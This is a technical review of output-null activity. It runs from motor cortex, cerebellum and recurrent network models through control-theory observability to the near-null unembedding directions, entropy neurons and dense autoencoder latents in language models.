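How much lower is unclear. Under the hypothesis, the output determines how often each null pattern occurs but not which one occurs at a given moment, so the remaining variation could still carry information. The task also gave the monkeys no reason to use the null dimensions for anything else. They had only an hour or two with each new map, and the researchers note that weeks of practice might weaken the link between output and null activity. In Amematsro and colleagues' force task, monkeys produced nearly the same forces with different null activity when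 the game was inverted, which suggests that the link can change with the task. Their readout was fitted, however, so the comparison is indirect.

### Visual feedback reaches the null dimensions first

Stavisky, Kao and colleagues (2017), in *Motor cortical visuomotor feedback activity is initially isolated from downstream targets*, used a BCI to study a case in which null activity does seem to serve a function. They gave macaques visual feedback showing that their movement had been disturbed. Motor cortex responds to such feedback almost immediately, but the correction comes later. The response appeared first in output-null dimensions and only later in output-potent ones.

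In *Did something jostle my arm?*, a Stanford Engineering news article about the study, Sergey Stavisky compares the null dimensions to "a scratch pad" for a rough draft. Engineers had worried that the brain's first reaction to a surprise would reach a prosthetic arm and make it jerk. If that reaction stays in the decoder's null dimensions, it will not affect the arm.

A threshold or an inhibitory gate in the spinal cord could also explain why preparatory activity does not move the arm, by blocking it before it reaches the muscles. A linear decoder has no threshold or gate, so any response in its potent dimensions immediately changes the cursor's velocity. An early response that does not change the velocity must therefore cancel within the recorded population.

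The potent response could seem to start later than the null response even if feedback triggered both at once, because a weaker potent response would take longer to rise above the noise. A true delay means the mixture of null and potent activity changes over time, as it would if the network first processed the feedback and then issued a correction.

This result may be compatible with the link that Hennig and colleagues found between null and potent activity, although the two seem to conflict at first. Their hypothesis allows a range of null patterns for each cursor movement, and a brief response to feedback could stay within that range.

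### Measuring each cell's pull on the eyes

A BCI's readout is known exactly, but the brain did not evolve to use it. Fakharian, Shoup and colleagues (2025) measured a natural readout in *A vector calculus for neural computation in the cerebellum*. They recorded 520 Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, in marmosets that made saccades to visual targets. The cells were in a region that helps control the eyes.

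A Purkinje cell fires a steady stream of simple spikes. About once a second, an input called a climbing fibre triggers a complex spike, which briefly stops the simple spikes. Fakharian and colleagues used these pauses as natural experiments, comparing saccades that had the same start and target but occurred with or without a pause. The difference in eye velocity gave the direction in which silencing the cell pulled the eyes.

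This direction turned out to be, on average, the one to which the cell's climbing fibre responded most strongly. Fakharian and colleagues called it θ and gave each cell a potent vector,

w = (ρ / Σρ)(cos θ, sin θ),

where ρ measures how strongly the climbing fibre's response depends on direction, and the sum runs over all the cells. The length of the vector therefore comes from the climbing fibre's tuning and not directly from the movement of the eyes. To justify this, the researchers divided the cells into three groups by ρ and found that silencing cells with a larger ρ deflected the eyes further.

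The null-space explanation also assumes that the effects of different neurons add up. To test this, the researchers looked for saccades during which two recorded cells fell silent together. If each cell pulls the eyes by one unit and their vectors are 70 degrees apart, together they pull 2 cos 35° ≈ 1.64 units in the direction halfway between them. The observed deflections matched the predicted sums in size and direction, both for pairs with nearly parallel vectors and for pairs with vectors about 70 degrees apart.

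One climbing fibre contacts about eight Purkinje cells, and neighbouring climbing fibres tend to fire together. Fakharian and colleagues therefore think each deflection came from many cells falling silent at once. The potent vector describes the effect of a small group of neighbouring cells, and the recorded cell serves to identify that group.

Another weakness is that the researchers did not choose when the interruptions happened, and climbing fibres also respond to the direction of a coming movement. A fibre might have been slightly more likely to fire when a saccade was already going to veer toward θ, which would produce a measured deflection toward θ even if the silence had no effect. Matching the starting point and target reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

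### Cancellation across the population

Individual Purkinje cells changed their firing for saccades in every direction, and many stayed active long after the eyes had stopped. To find the combined effect of this firing, Fakharian and colleagues multiplied each cell's firing rate by its potent vector, reversed the sign because the vectors describe the effect of a cell's silence, and summed the results.

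The part of the sum perpendicular to the saccade stayed near zero throughout. The part along the saccade was positive at first and became negative when the eyes began to slow down. Fakharian and colleagues conclude that the population helps accelerate the eyes and then stop them.

The cancellation perpendicular to the saccade depends on a symmetry in the firing rates. A cell fired about equally for two saccades at the same angle on either side of its potent vector. Suppose two cells of equal strength have potent vectors 45 degrees above and 45 degrees below the horizontal. If both fire at a rate r during a rightward saccade, their contributions are −r(0.71, 0.71) and −r(0.71, −0.71). These add up to −r(1.41, 0), so only the horizontal part remains.

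For the whole population to cancel like this, each cell needs a partner on the other side of the saccade. The recordings did not sample all directions evenly, so Fakharian and colleagues assumed that the full population covers them evenly and replaced each recorded cell with eight copies whose vectors pointed in eight evenly spaced directions. If the firing rates are symmetric, this replacement guarantees that the perpendicular parts cancel. The evidence for cancellation therefore depends on both the measured symmetry and an assumption about the unrecorded cells.

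The activity after the saccade is stronger evidence, because symmetry alone would not make it cancel. As the saccade ended, the difference between a cell's firing rates for saccades toward θ and for saccades in the opposite direction returned to zero. If the cell had kept firing more after saccades toward θ, it would have kept pushing the eyes along that line. The cells remained active but their combined effect on the eyes disappeared, which resembles the puzzle of preparation in motor cortex.

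A cell's firing rate also poorly predicted its contribution. The researchers compared a group of cells with large ρ to a group with small ρ. Firing rates in the two groups changed by similar amounts during saccades, and the researchers gave every cell a vector of the same length. The large-ρ group's combined output was still about twice as large as the small-ρ group's, because more of the firing in the small-ρ group cancelled.

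For saccades toward a target that could bring a reward, the cancellation became more precise as the movements grew larger and faster, but it became less precise for saccades with no reward at stake. The wiring from these cells to the eye muscles presumably stayed the same, so the change must come from the pattern of activity.

Fakharian and colleagues say that neurons often fire to prevent other neurons from affecting behaviour. The data are stronger evidence that the spikes cancel than that the neurons fire for this purpose. Slow cells that partly cancel each other can produce a faster signal than any of them could alone, which would explain some of the opposing spikes, but not why cells fire for saccades perpendicular to their vectors, where the cancellation is complete. They suggest that this firing might be a reserve for learning or, more likely, that it matters when the head and body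 are also free to move.

### Interneurons that did not fit

Local interneurons inhibit the Purkinje cells. Fakharian and colleagues recorded 798 cells that they identified as probable local interneurons. They sorted these into pMLI1 cells, which inhibit Purkinje cells, and pMLI2 cells, which inhibit pMLI1 cells.

An interneuron has no climbing fibre of its own to supply a potent vector. The researchers therefore used spike timing to find cliques, groups of neurons that strongly influence one another's firing, and gave each interneuron the vector of the Purkinje cells in its clique. When they repeated the population sum, the perpendicular activity nearly cancelled during the saccade for the pMLI2 cells but not for the pMLI1 cells.

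Fakharian and colleagues do not know why, though they note that pMLI1 cells may consist of two subtypes. The borrowed vectors could be wrong for one of them. Or the vectors could be right, with the cancellation happening only in the Purkinje cells. The eyes depend on the output of the cerebellar cortex, so perpendicular activity in an intermediate stage does not affect them if other inputs to the Purkinje cells offset it. The exception does not contradict the Purkinje cell result, but it counts against the idea that every cell type in the circuit follows the same rule.

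### Which dimensions recover after silencing

Optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified neurons, lets experimenters choose when to disturb the activity, whereas they don't control when climbing fibres fire. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) silenced much of the premotor cortex on one side of the brain while mice were planning to lick in a particular direction.

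When the silencing ended, the network quickly restored the part of the activity that drives the specific upcoming movement, but other changes remained. When the researchers silenced both hemispheres, the difference in activity between the planned movements did not return. Li and colleagues conclude that each hemisphere can use information from the other to restore its own activity.

The mouse was not yet licking, so the dimensions in which activity was restored were output-null for the muscles at the time. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* presents a model of motor cortex that predicts this kind of recovery. It calls such dimensions prospectively potent because activity along them will shape the movement later. The output-null dimensions during preparation therefore include some in which the network corrects errors and others in which it lets them persist. A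 readout fitted to muscle activity at that moment would not distinguish between the two.

This looks like the minimal intervention strategy that did badly in the BCI experiment. But Hennig and colleagues studied the patterns the brain produces by itself, while Li and colleagues pushed activity away from those patterns. A network can consistently produce certain null patterns and still not restore them after a disturbance.

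*Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of models of movement, describes later work on the same part of the mouse brain. In that work, activity disturbed by light either returned quickly to its earlier position along the dimension that separates the two choices or switched to the position for the opposite choice, without settling in between.

In *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, O'Shea and Duncker used light and electrical stimulation to disturb motor cortex while monkeys reached. They report that the dynamics behind the task were sensitive to disturbance only within a small set of dimensions. If so, many large changes in firing would be null in a stronger sense than for the muscles alone, because they would also have little effect on how the task-related activity unfolds.

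### What perturbation adds to recording

Perturbation experiments can address Lebedev's objection to fitted readouts. If an experimenter silences neurons at random times and the movement changes, a shared input cannot explain the difference. Perturbations can also separate the effects of neurons that always fire together during normal behaviour, which regression cannot do.

Mapping a whole null space this way takes a lot of data. A linear readout from n neurons has n unknown weights for each output, and determining them all takes n independent perturbations. If the neurons' effects did not add up, n perturbations would not be enough, because each combination of neurons could have a different effect, and 520 Purkinje cells form 134,940 pairs, before counting larger groups. Fakharian and colleagues therefore depend on their superposition test to predict the effect of a population from the effects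 of its members. They tested superposition on pairs, but their sum over the whole population assumes that it also holds for hundreds of cells at once.

Strong stimulation can also create patterns that the brain never produces. If such a pattern has no effect, it may be null, but we learn little from it about the null activity that the brain uses. A BCI avoids this problem by letting the animal generate its own activity, but it replaces the natural readout.

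The movements in these experiments were also simple. A cursor on a screen and an eye making a saccade each move in two dimensions, and the mice only had to choose where to lick. Hennig and colleagues expect null and potent activity to remain linked during arm movements, which have more output dimensions, and suggest testing this with a robotic limb. Fakharian and colleagues expect one of their results to change in a richer task, because activity that cancels completely for the eyes might not cancel when the head can also turn.

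## Theory and recurrent network models

Activity in motor cortex before a reach can be output-null, meaning it has no immediate effect on the muscles, and still shape the movement that follows. The readout alone can't explain this because it determines only what the muscles receive at a given moment. Whether null activity affects the muscles later depends on the network's dynamics, meaning how its activity at one moment produces its activity at the next.

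### Null now and null for good

The simplest model with both a readout and dynamics is

x(t+1) = Ax(t), y(t) = Cx(t).

Here x(t) is the activity of n units at time step t, and y(t) is the output. C is the readout matrix, and A is an n-by-n matrix that turns the activity at each step into the activity at the next.

The outputs are Cx(0), then CAx(0), then CA²x(0), and so on. Adding a change δ to the starting activity therefore changes the output t steps later by CAᵗδ. The change is null now if Cδ = 0, but it is null for good only if

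Cδ = 0, CAδ = 0, CA²δ = 0, …

Control theorists call the set of all such changes the unobservable subspace, because nobody could detect them from the outputs alone.

Lall shows in *Observability and state estimation* that only the first n conditions need to be checked. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, Aⁿ is a weighted sum of the lower powers of A, including the identity matrix. So if the first n conditions hold, CAⁿδ is also zero, and the same argument applies to every later step. In a linear network with fixed dynamics, a change that doesn't affect any of the first n outputs therefore won't affect any later output.

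If δ is in the unobservable subspace, so is Aδ, because the outputs that follow from Aδ are the same as those that follow from δ after the first step. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, describe the subspace as the largest one inside the null space of C that A maps into itself. Activity there could be transformed many times, but in a linear network it would never affect this output.

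Suppose a network has two units and C = (1,0), so that the output is the activity of the first unit. The activity (0,a) is currently output-null, but how it evolves depends on A.

If A rotates the activity by 90 degrees, it sends (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, x₁). The activity (0,a) becomes (−a,0), so the output is 0 now and −a at the next step. CA is (0,−1), which together with C spans the activity space, so the unobservable subspace contains only zero. The second unit's activity is a simple form of preparation because it sets the size and sign of the next output without affecting the current one.

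If A is the identity matrix, (0,a) does not change over time. CAᵗ is (1,0) at every step, so every activity of the form (0,a) is permanently output-null. The network stores a indefinitely, but the stored value is useless unless another readout receives the second unit's activity or the dynamics change.

A network could also use the identity during a delay and switch to the rotation after a go signal, so that it would hold a throughout the delay and then release it. The n-step limit does not apply here because A changes, as it does from layer to layer in a transformer.

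Inputs can also affect whether activity appears output-null. In a linear network, the effect of a known input adds to the output, so an observer can subtract it. This fails in a nonlinear network, where the activity's effect on the output can depend on the input. If the activity sets a gain, as Darlington and Lisberger propose for pursuit eye movements, an observer who never tested it with the input that the gain multiplies would wrongly classify it as permanently null.

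A reader's sampling times also affect what it can detect. Dahleh and colleagues give the example of an oscillating particle whose position is measured at regular intervals. Its velocity doesn't affect the first measurement but normally affects the second. However, if the particle completes a cycle every second and is measured every half second, its position changes sign from one measurement to the next, whatever its velocity.

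Few directions in a real network are exactly null for good, so it helps to have a measure of degree. Adding up the squared effects of δ on all outputs gives

‖Cδ‖² + ‖CAδ‖² + ‖CA²δ‖² + … = δᵀQδ,

where Q = CᵀC + AᵀCᵀCA + … is called the observability Gramian. The sum is finite if activity dies away over time. Suppose that the rotation also shrinks the activity by 10% at each step. A change of (1,0) then has a total effect of 2.91, and a change of (0,1) has a total effect of 2.36. The direction that is completely null now has 81% of the total effect of the direction that is potent now. If the output is noisy, Lall shows that the inverse of Q describes the error in an observer's best estimate of the starting activity. Directions with little total effect are therefore the hardest to recover from the output.

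### A stable memory in changing activity

In a typical working-memory task, an animal sees a stimulus, waits, and compares it with another one. Many neurons in prefrontal cortex keep changing their firing during the wait, although the memory has to stay the same. Druckmann and Chklovskii (2012), in *Neuronal Circuits Underlying Persistent Representations Despite Time Varying Activity*, show that these changes need not represent anything, though they could represent something that is changing, such as the time since the stimulus.

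In one recurrent network model of memory, each neuron has a feature vector, its contribution to the stored stimulus per unit of activity. The stored stimulus is s = Da, where a is the neurons' activity and the columns of D are the feature vectors. When there are more neurons than stimulus dimensions, D has a null space, and activity can change within it without changing s.

The connections between the neurons must keep the changes there. In the model, activity follows

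τ da/dt = −a + La,

where τ is a time constant and L contains the connection weights. The stimulus then changes at the rate D(−a + La)/τ, which is zero for every pattern of activity only if DL = D. This means that if we multiply the feature vectors of a neuron's targets by the weights of its connections to them, the sum is the neuron's own feature vector. As the neuron's activity decays, its targets make up exactly for the lost contribution. Druckmann and Chklovskii had proposed that such networks could hold a percept steady in an earlier conference paper, *Over-complete representations on recurrent neural networks can support persistent percepts* (2010).

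For example, a network of two neurons can store the value a₁ + a₂ if each neuron excites only the other, with a weight of 1. If the activity starts at (6, 0), it moves toward (3, 3) and passes through about (3.4, 2.6) after one time constant. The activity of both neurons changes, but the stored value stays at 6.

The rule DL = D also ensures that activity in the null space of D never affects the output, even at later times. The memory is in the potent dimensions, so a readout with the matrix D can always recover it. In the example with the identity matrix, the readout could not recover the memory at all.

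In simulations, a small network stored a two-dimensional stimulus exactly while its activity oscillated for more than 30 time constants. In a larger network, the firing rates of some neurons rose steadily, some fell, and others stayed constant, much as in prefrontal recordings. Many sets of connections satisfy the rule, and Druckmann and Chklovskii chose sparse ones because synapses take up space and use energy. In their model of sensory cortex, pairs of neurons connected in both directions were nearly five times as common as expected by chance, compared with four times in cortical data. Other rules that connect similar neurons would also produce an excess of such pairs, so this agreement is weak evidence for their rule.

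The model's main weakness is that its connections must be precise. If DL = αD, with α slightly below 1, the stored value decays with a time constant of τ/(1 − α) instead of persisting. The simulations used a τ of 10 milliseconds, so weights that are 1% too weak (α = 0.99) would give a time constant of one second. If the weights were 1% too strong, the stored value would grow. Druckmann and Chklovskii use values of α below 1 to model the short persistence of activity in sensory areas. They acknowledge that longer memories require fine-tuning, as in many other models of persistent activity.

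They also don't rule out that prefrontal neurons keep track of time, or that the memory depends only on the few neurons whose firing stays constant. But their model predicts that changes in activity during a delay will avoid the directions that distinguish stimuli. This is hard to test with a small sample of neurons, which may miss some of the changes that cancel out.

### Preparation as a control problem

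In the rotation example, an error in the second unit's activity before the movement causes an equally large error in the output. A large network with few outputs can tolerate many more errors. In *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, Kao, Sadabadi and Hennequin work out which errors matter and how a network could correct them quickly.

Their main model has 200 neurons, with a linear readout that sets the torques at the two joints of a simulated arm. For each of eight reaches, they searched for a starting state from which the network's own dynamics would produce the right torques. They then tested how small deviations from this state affected the reach.

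Some deviations were prospectively potent, meaning that they changed the torques during the movement. Others were approximately and permanently null, either because the changes they caused in the neurons' later activity cancelled at the readout or because they decayed before they had much effect. A starting state is immediately null because it produces no torque, but prospectively potent because it determines the reach.

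They measured a deviation's potency by the total squared error in torque that would follow if the movement began at that moment. With linear dynamics this is δᵀQδ, where δ is the deviation and Q is the continuous-time observability Gramian. About eight dimensions were potent. The readout has two outputs, so at most two dimensions can affect torque at any one moment. Q also includes dimensions that affect torque later, because a reach requires the right torques throughout.

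The simplest way to prepare would be to apply a constant input that makes the desired state the network's resting point, and wait. The network then settles at its own pace, which is about as slow as the movement. Even after 300 milliseconds of preparation, the reaches were still badly distorted. Kao and colleagues instead looked for the input that minimizes

∫ (prospective error + λ × energy of the input) dt,

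where λ sets the cost of using strong inputs. The solution adds a correction, Kδ, to the constant input. The matrix K is the same for every reach, so the correction depends only on how far the network is from where it should be. With this feedback, the reaches were accurate after about 50 milliseconds.

Because the model penalizes strong inputs, the feedback mainly corrects errors in the potent directions, while errors in other directions persist or even grow. Neurons therefore need not reach steady firing rates before a movement is ready, and the activity just before the movement can differ between short and long delays, as it did in earlier recordings from monkeys.

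The model of Kao and colleagues also explains why preparation and movement use separate dimensions, a separation that none of the four models examined by Elsayed and colleagues could reproduce. With feedback, the alignment index was low in all three classes of trained network, as it was in recordings from two monkeys. With only a constant input, it was close to the value for random dimensions. Kao and colleagues give two reasons for the low index. First, the networks amplify the starting state when movement begins, and because this growth cannot continue in a stable network, the activity must turn away from its original direction. Second, the feedback suppresses early fluctuations along the potent directions, which the movement will use.

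Kao and colleagues then simulated an experiment like the one in which Li and colleagues silenced premotor cortex in mice. They strongly excited 60% of the model's inhibitory neurons for 400 milliseconds during preparation. Afterwards, activity recovered quickly in the dimensions that distinguished the reaches, but not in two other sets of dimensions, which were 729 times and 8 times less potent. The arm still reached the target because the remaining deviations were in directions that did not disrupt the reach. When Kao and colleagues shuffled these deviations among the neurons, which changed their direction but not their overall size, the reaches went wrong.

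In one proposal, the feedback passes through the thalamus, and the basal ganglia switch it on for preparation and off to start the movement. This is a biological version of changing A at the go signal. If this is right, exciting the output neurons of the basal ganglia during preparation should slow preparation, and silencing them during a movement should disrupt the movement.

The model explains less about why the arm stays still during preparation. Kao and colleagues chose the readout so that all eight starting states would be in its null space, but the activity still produced small torques on the way to those states. The arm's mechanics integrate torque twice to give position, so even small torques would have made the hand drift. The researchers manually set them to zero, and without that step the model would need a gate to block them. In a version that also penalized torque during preparation,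 feedback kept the activity close to the null space, which shows that a network can prepare quickly without moving the arm.

### Aligned and oblique networks

How much of a trained network's activity is null can depend on a setting that modellers often leave at its default. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, studied the size of the readout weights. For one output z with readout weights w, they define the correlation between readout and activity as

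ρ = wᵀx / (‖w‖ ‖x‖), so that z = ρ ‖w‖ ‖x‖.

A recurrent network is aligned if its readout direction lies among the leading principal components of its activity, and oblique if the readout is nearly perpendicular to those components. Most of an oblique network's activity is therefore nearly output-null, and a small part of it produces the output.

Suppose that the output must be 1 and the activity vector has a length of 10. If the readout weight vector has a length of 0.1, then ρ, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, must be 1. If the weight vector has a length of 1, ρ must be 0.1, which puts the activity about 84 degrees away from the readout.

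A network with large readout weights could instead shrink its activity and keep ρ high. Schuessler and colleagues argue that noise prevents this in recurrent networks. With large weights, training first produces a solution that noise easily disrupts, then slowly turns it into a stable, oblique one.

"Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks" studied networks of 512 units trained on five neuroscience tasks, including a memory task and a decision task. The vector of readout weights for each output started with a length of either about 1 or about 0.044. Training could change all the weights, but the difference in size remained. In every task, networks with large readout weights became oblique and those with small ones became aligned. Some differences between the two regimes were weaker when the recurrent connections also started small, so readout size is not the only influence.

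In one task, a network's two outputs had to trace a circle, either clockwise or anticlockwise. In an aligned network, the two leading components reconstructed the outputs with an R² of 0.99. In an oblique network, they gave an R² of 0.005, and a good reconstruction needed eight components, even though five captured 90% of the variance in activity. Activity in the oblique network's leading components also rotated in the same direction for both circles. Earlier recordings from monkeys turning a pedal forwards and backwards had shown the same pattern. Activity in the leading dimensions of motor cortex rotated in the same direction for both movements, while muscle activity rotated in opposite directions.

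Oblique networks trained on the same task also differed more from one another than aligned networks did. The output of an oblique network places few constraints on its largest activity patterns, so chance differences can build up during training.

Large readout weights also amplify noise along the readout direction. Oblique networks develop negative feedback that suppresses this noise, so their activity fluctuates less along the readout than along a random direction. In aligned networks, activity fluctuates more along the readout, because the feedback that sustains the main activity also amplifies noise in that direction.

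Oblique and aligned networks also respond differently to disturbances. In the circle task, Schuessler and colleagues pushed an oblique network's activity along the readout direction, which is the most output-potent. The output jumped to about 80, far outside its normal range of −1 to 1, but later returned to its original course. An equally large push along the leading component, which is nearly output-null, had a much smaller immediate effect but permanently shifted the timing of the output. In an aligned network, both pushes had lasting effects.

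Schuessler and colleagues then measured ρ in monkey recordings. They also compared the number of principal components needed to reconstruct the movement with the number needed to capture 90% of the variance in activity.

| Recordings | Correlation ρ | Components for movement ÷ components for activity |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a pedal | 0.04–0.07 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Reaching for targets or through a maze | 0.13 | 0.4–0.5 |
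| Controlling a BCI cursor | 0.17–0.23 | 0.03–0.06 in the two largest data sets |

The data sets from natural movements are more oblique than those from BCI tasks, but they differ by degree, whereas the simulated networks fall into two distinct groups.

Part of the difference comes from the experiments. BCI researchers usually choose a readout within the leading components, which builds in some alignment. For natural movements, Schuessler and colleagues had to estimate the readout by regression. The pedalling data were also averaged over many trials, while the other data came from single trials. The number of neurons also matters, because a random readout of 100 neurons would typically have a correlation of about 0.1 with their activity, in the same range as the measured values.

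### What a model that fits the data proves

If a network reproduces recordings, its mechanism could produce them, but other mechanisms might do so equally well. For a linear network, one can construct alternatives by replacing the dynamics matrix A with T⁻¹AT, the readout matrix C with CT, and the starting activity x(0) with T⁻¹x(0), where T is any invertible matrix. T and T⁻¹ cancel, so every output CAᵗx(0) stays the same.

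Kao and colleagues used this method to build networks that made the same movements as their trained networks but did not amplify the starting state. When they held each network at its starting state throughout preparation, activity during preparation and movement overlapped more in the new networks than in the trained ones. Both sets of networks have the same number of permanently null dimensions, since T only relabels them, but the share of activity in those dimensions can be quite different, so it cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

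Matching neural data as well as behaviour rules out more alternatives, but only if the modeller did not build in the match. Kao and colleagues required the starting states to be output-null, so this property of the model is not evidence about the brain. However, they did not require preparation and movement to use separate dimensions, so the low alignment index counts as a success for the model.

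A modeller can also build in a result by accident through the choice of initial weights. Schuessler and colleagues point out that standard software starts training with large readout weights, which lead to oblique networks. If a network trained this way has mostly null activity, as motor cortex does, the default weights may be part of the reason. The size of the brain's readout weights is unknown, and the correlations in the table are only indirect evidence about it.

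Feedback control and a constant input both eventually produce accurate reaches, but only feedback control is fast enough and gives the low alignment index. A network that replays a stored copy of the ideal input would match feedback control until something disturbed it, but it would not correct the resulting error. The selective recovery in mice is therefore better evidence for feedback than a fit to undisturbed activity would be, because the replay network could fit that activity equally well.

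Schuessler and colleagues suggest a similar test of their theory, in which the experimenter increases the size of a BCI's readout weights and trains animals to use the new readout. If the theory applies to the brain, larger weights should lead to more oblique activity, with less noise along the readout and greater differences between animals.

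## What the weights of language models show

Neuroscientists have to estimate how motor cortex activity maps to muscle activity, but the unembedding of an open language model is a matrix in a file. Anyone can calculate its singular directions without running the model. Activations saved while the model processes text then show how much of the residual stream lies along those directions.

### How small the smallest singular values are

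GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix nearly has an exact null space. Stolfo and colleagues found that its singular values drop sharply to almost zero near index 755 of 768, so the matrix maps about a dozen directions close to zero.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) came across the same directions through an attack that recovers a model's width by querying it. For GPT-2 Small, the attack gave 757 instead of 768. The researchers then inspected the model's final activations for 10,000 queries and found only 757 directions in bfloat16, a number format that keeps two or three significant digits, but all 768 in a more precise format. Whether the other 11 directions are exactly null therefore depends partly on rounding.

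By contrast, Cancedda found that the unembeddings of the LLaMA-2 models have one very large singular value, whose direction mostly tracks token frequency. The remaining singular values form a long tail that falls only at the very end.

Xu examined seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, and found no gap in the singular values at the 5% cutoff. In every model, the largest singular value in the bottom 5% was within 0.3% of the next one up. The mean square of the bottom singular values was 31–41% of the mean square over all directions, so the unembedding amplifies a typical bottom direction more than half as strongly as a typical direction overall. The 5% cutoff is therefore a convention in these ten models, and most of the directions below it are far from null. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, a visible drop separates the effective null space from the rest.

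The Qwen3 models are a partial exception. Two singular values in Qwen3-8B and three in Qwen3-1.7B are close to zero, at less than a twentieth of the median of the smallest 5% of singular values. They come from the weights of the final normalization, not from the unembedding matrix, so they appear only if the analysis includes those weights.

### The choice of basis

Researchers "fold in" the final normalization's learned weights, γ, by multiplying each column of the unembedding matrix by the corresponding weight. The singular directions then describe the vector before γ scales it. Without folding, they describe the vector after scaling.

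A separate step, centring over the vocabulary, subtracts each column's average over all tokens from that column. This removes the shift shared by all logits, which the softmax ignores.

Both steps can change which directions count as bottom. The table shows a model with four tokens and three coordinates. The three columns of its unembedding are perpendicular, so each coordinate is a singular direction.

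| Coordinate | Effect on the four logits | γ | Singular value, raw | Folded | Folded and centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Third | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0.01 | 1.41 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

In the raw basis, the unembedding amplifies the first coordinate most, but centring makes that coordinate exactly null. The third coordinate falls almost to zero when γ is folded in, as happens in Qwen3. The columns in real models are not perpendicular, so folding and centring rotate the singular directions as well as reordering them.

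Xu centres the unembedding, as do Stolfo and colleagues, but Cancedda does not. LayerNorm makes one direction exactly null, so models that use it need one more step. Xu leaves that direction out, which gives Pythia-1B 2,047 singular directions instead of 2,048. Stolfo and colleagues describe subtracting the average from each row of the weights that read from the residual stream. For the unembedding, this would make one singular value zero whatever the model had learned. One of GPT-2 Small's near-zero values may therefore be due to LayerNorm rather than training.

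Singular values weight all tokens equally in any basis. Xu's calculation even includes the padding rows, which match no real token and to which the models assign almost no probability. Each counts as much as the row for "the" in determining which directions have the smallest singular values.

### Which components write there

The weights also show which parts of a model can write to the bottom directions. Each attention head and MLP layer has an output matrix whose columns are the vectors that it can add to the residual stream. For each singular direction vᵢ of the unembedding, Cancedda computes

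jᵢ = ‖vᵢᵀM‖,

where M is the component's output matrix. A component that could write equally strongly in all directions would have the same jᵢ everywhere. A peak at the end of the spectrum means that its output vectors point largely into the dark subspace, the bottom 5% of directions. The same calculation on input matrices shows where a component can read.

The components vary widely. Cancedda shows the output matrices of four of the 5,120 attention heads in LLaMA-2 70B, and some of these matrices concentrate on the dark subspace. These examples show that such heads exist but not how common they are. In LLaMA-2 13B, the first MLP layer (layer 0) has a clear peak at the dark end.

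These projections show only what a component can write to the stream. A neuron's output vector adds nothing when the neuron is inactive, so stored activations are needed to show what the component actually writes. In LLaMA-2 13B, the MLP at layer 3 adds a very large and almost entirely dark vector at the first token. The vector stays in the stream until the last few layers, and Cancedda connects it to attention sinks.

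### Neurons with large weights and little effect on the logits

The same analysis works for single neurons. An MLP neuron adds its output vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Multiplying the output vector by the unembedding matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on each logit.

Some neurons have large output vectors that barely affect the logits. *VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) describes such neurons in GPT-2. Across 100 factual prompts, each of the last six layers of GPT-2 Medium had at least one neuron that was among the 100 most active of the layer's 4,096 more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally large output vectors, but the logit lens mapped them to nearly uniform distributions over tokens. Katz and Belinkov called them regularization neurons and suggested that they add something like a constant bias to the residual stream. They didn't test this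 by intervening on the neurons, whose contributions could vary in size even if they were always active.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found such neurons again, this time by examining the neurons with the largest weights. The models they studied were GPT-2 replicas trained from different random seeds with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Large weights increase this penalty, so a neuron that has them presumably does something that lowers the loss. Most of the neurons they examined responded to the token that marks the beginning of a text. But the neuron with the 15th largest weights in one replica of GPT-2 Medium, in the final layer, had the least variable effect on the logits of any neuron in the model.

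Since no later layer can read this neuron's output, Gurnee and colleagues proposed that it changes the model's confidence through the normalization scale, and called it an entropy neuron. They also found a neuron in the previous layer with large weights and nearly the opposite output vector. The cosine between the two vectors was −0.886, while the cosine between two random directions in a stream of this width is typically within about 0.03 of zero.

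The weight-decay argument is a reason to think that a neuron matters, but it doesn't identify what the neuron does. The search method also can't distinguish a neuron that writes to the bottom directions from one that raises every logit by the same amount, because it measures the variance of a neuron's effect across tokens, which is low for both. Only the first kind of neuron needs a near-null direction in the uncentred unembedding.

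Stolfo and colleagues checked the bottom directions themselves, using

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀw‖ / ‖w‖,

where w is the neuron's output vector and the columns of V₀ are the bottom k singular directions. If w lies entirely in the effective null space, ρ is 1. For a random vector in GPT-2 Small, with k = 12, it would be about √(12/768) ≈ 0.13. The six entropy neurons they selected in the model's final layer wrote almost exclusively to the effective null space. They found similar groups of neurons in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA-2 7B, taking the bottom 1% of directions as the null space. The pattern is thus not peculiar to GPT-2 Small, although most of these models are small by current standards.

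### A census with sparse autoencoders

A search through individual neurons can miss signals spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has an encoder vector, which determines when the latent is active, and a decoder vector, which the latent adds to the reconstruction.

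Most latents are active on few tokens, but some are "dense", meaning active on more than 10% of tokens. Dense latents reflect something in the residual stream, though many researchers suspected they were accidents of training the autoencoder. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the subspace that the dense latents span from stored activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents did not have this effect.

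Sun and colleagues then measured the fraction of each latent's encoder vector that lies in the last ten singular directions of the unembedding. At layer 25, the model's last, this fraction was above 0.2 for 0.4% of latents. Of these null-aligned latents, 75% were dense, and those accounted for 40% of all dense latents. About 0.75% of all latents were therefore dense, so a null-aligned latent was roughly a hundred times as likely to be dense as an average one.

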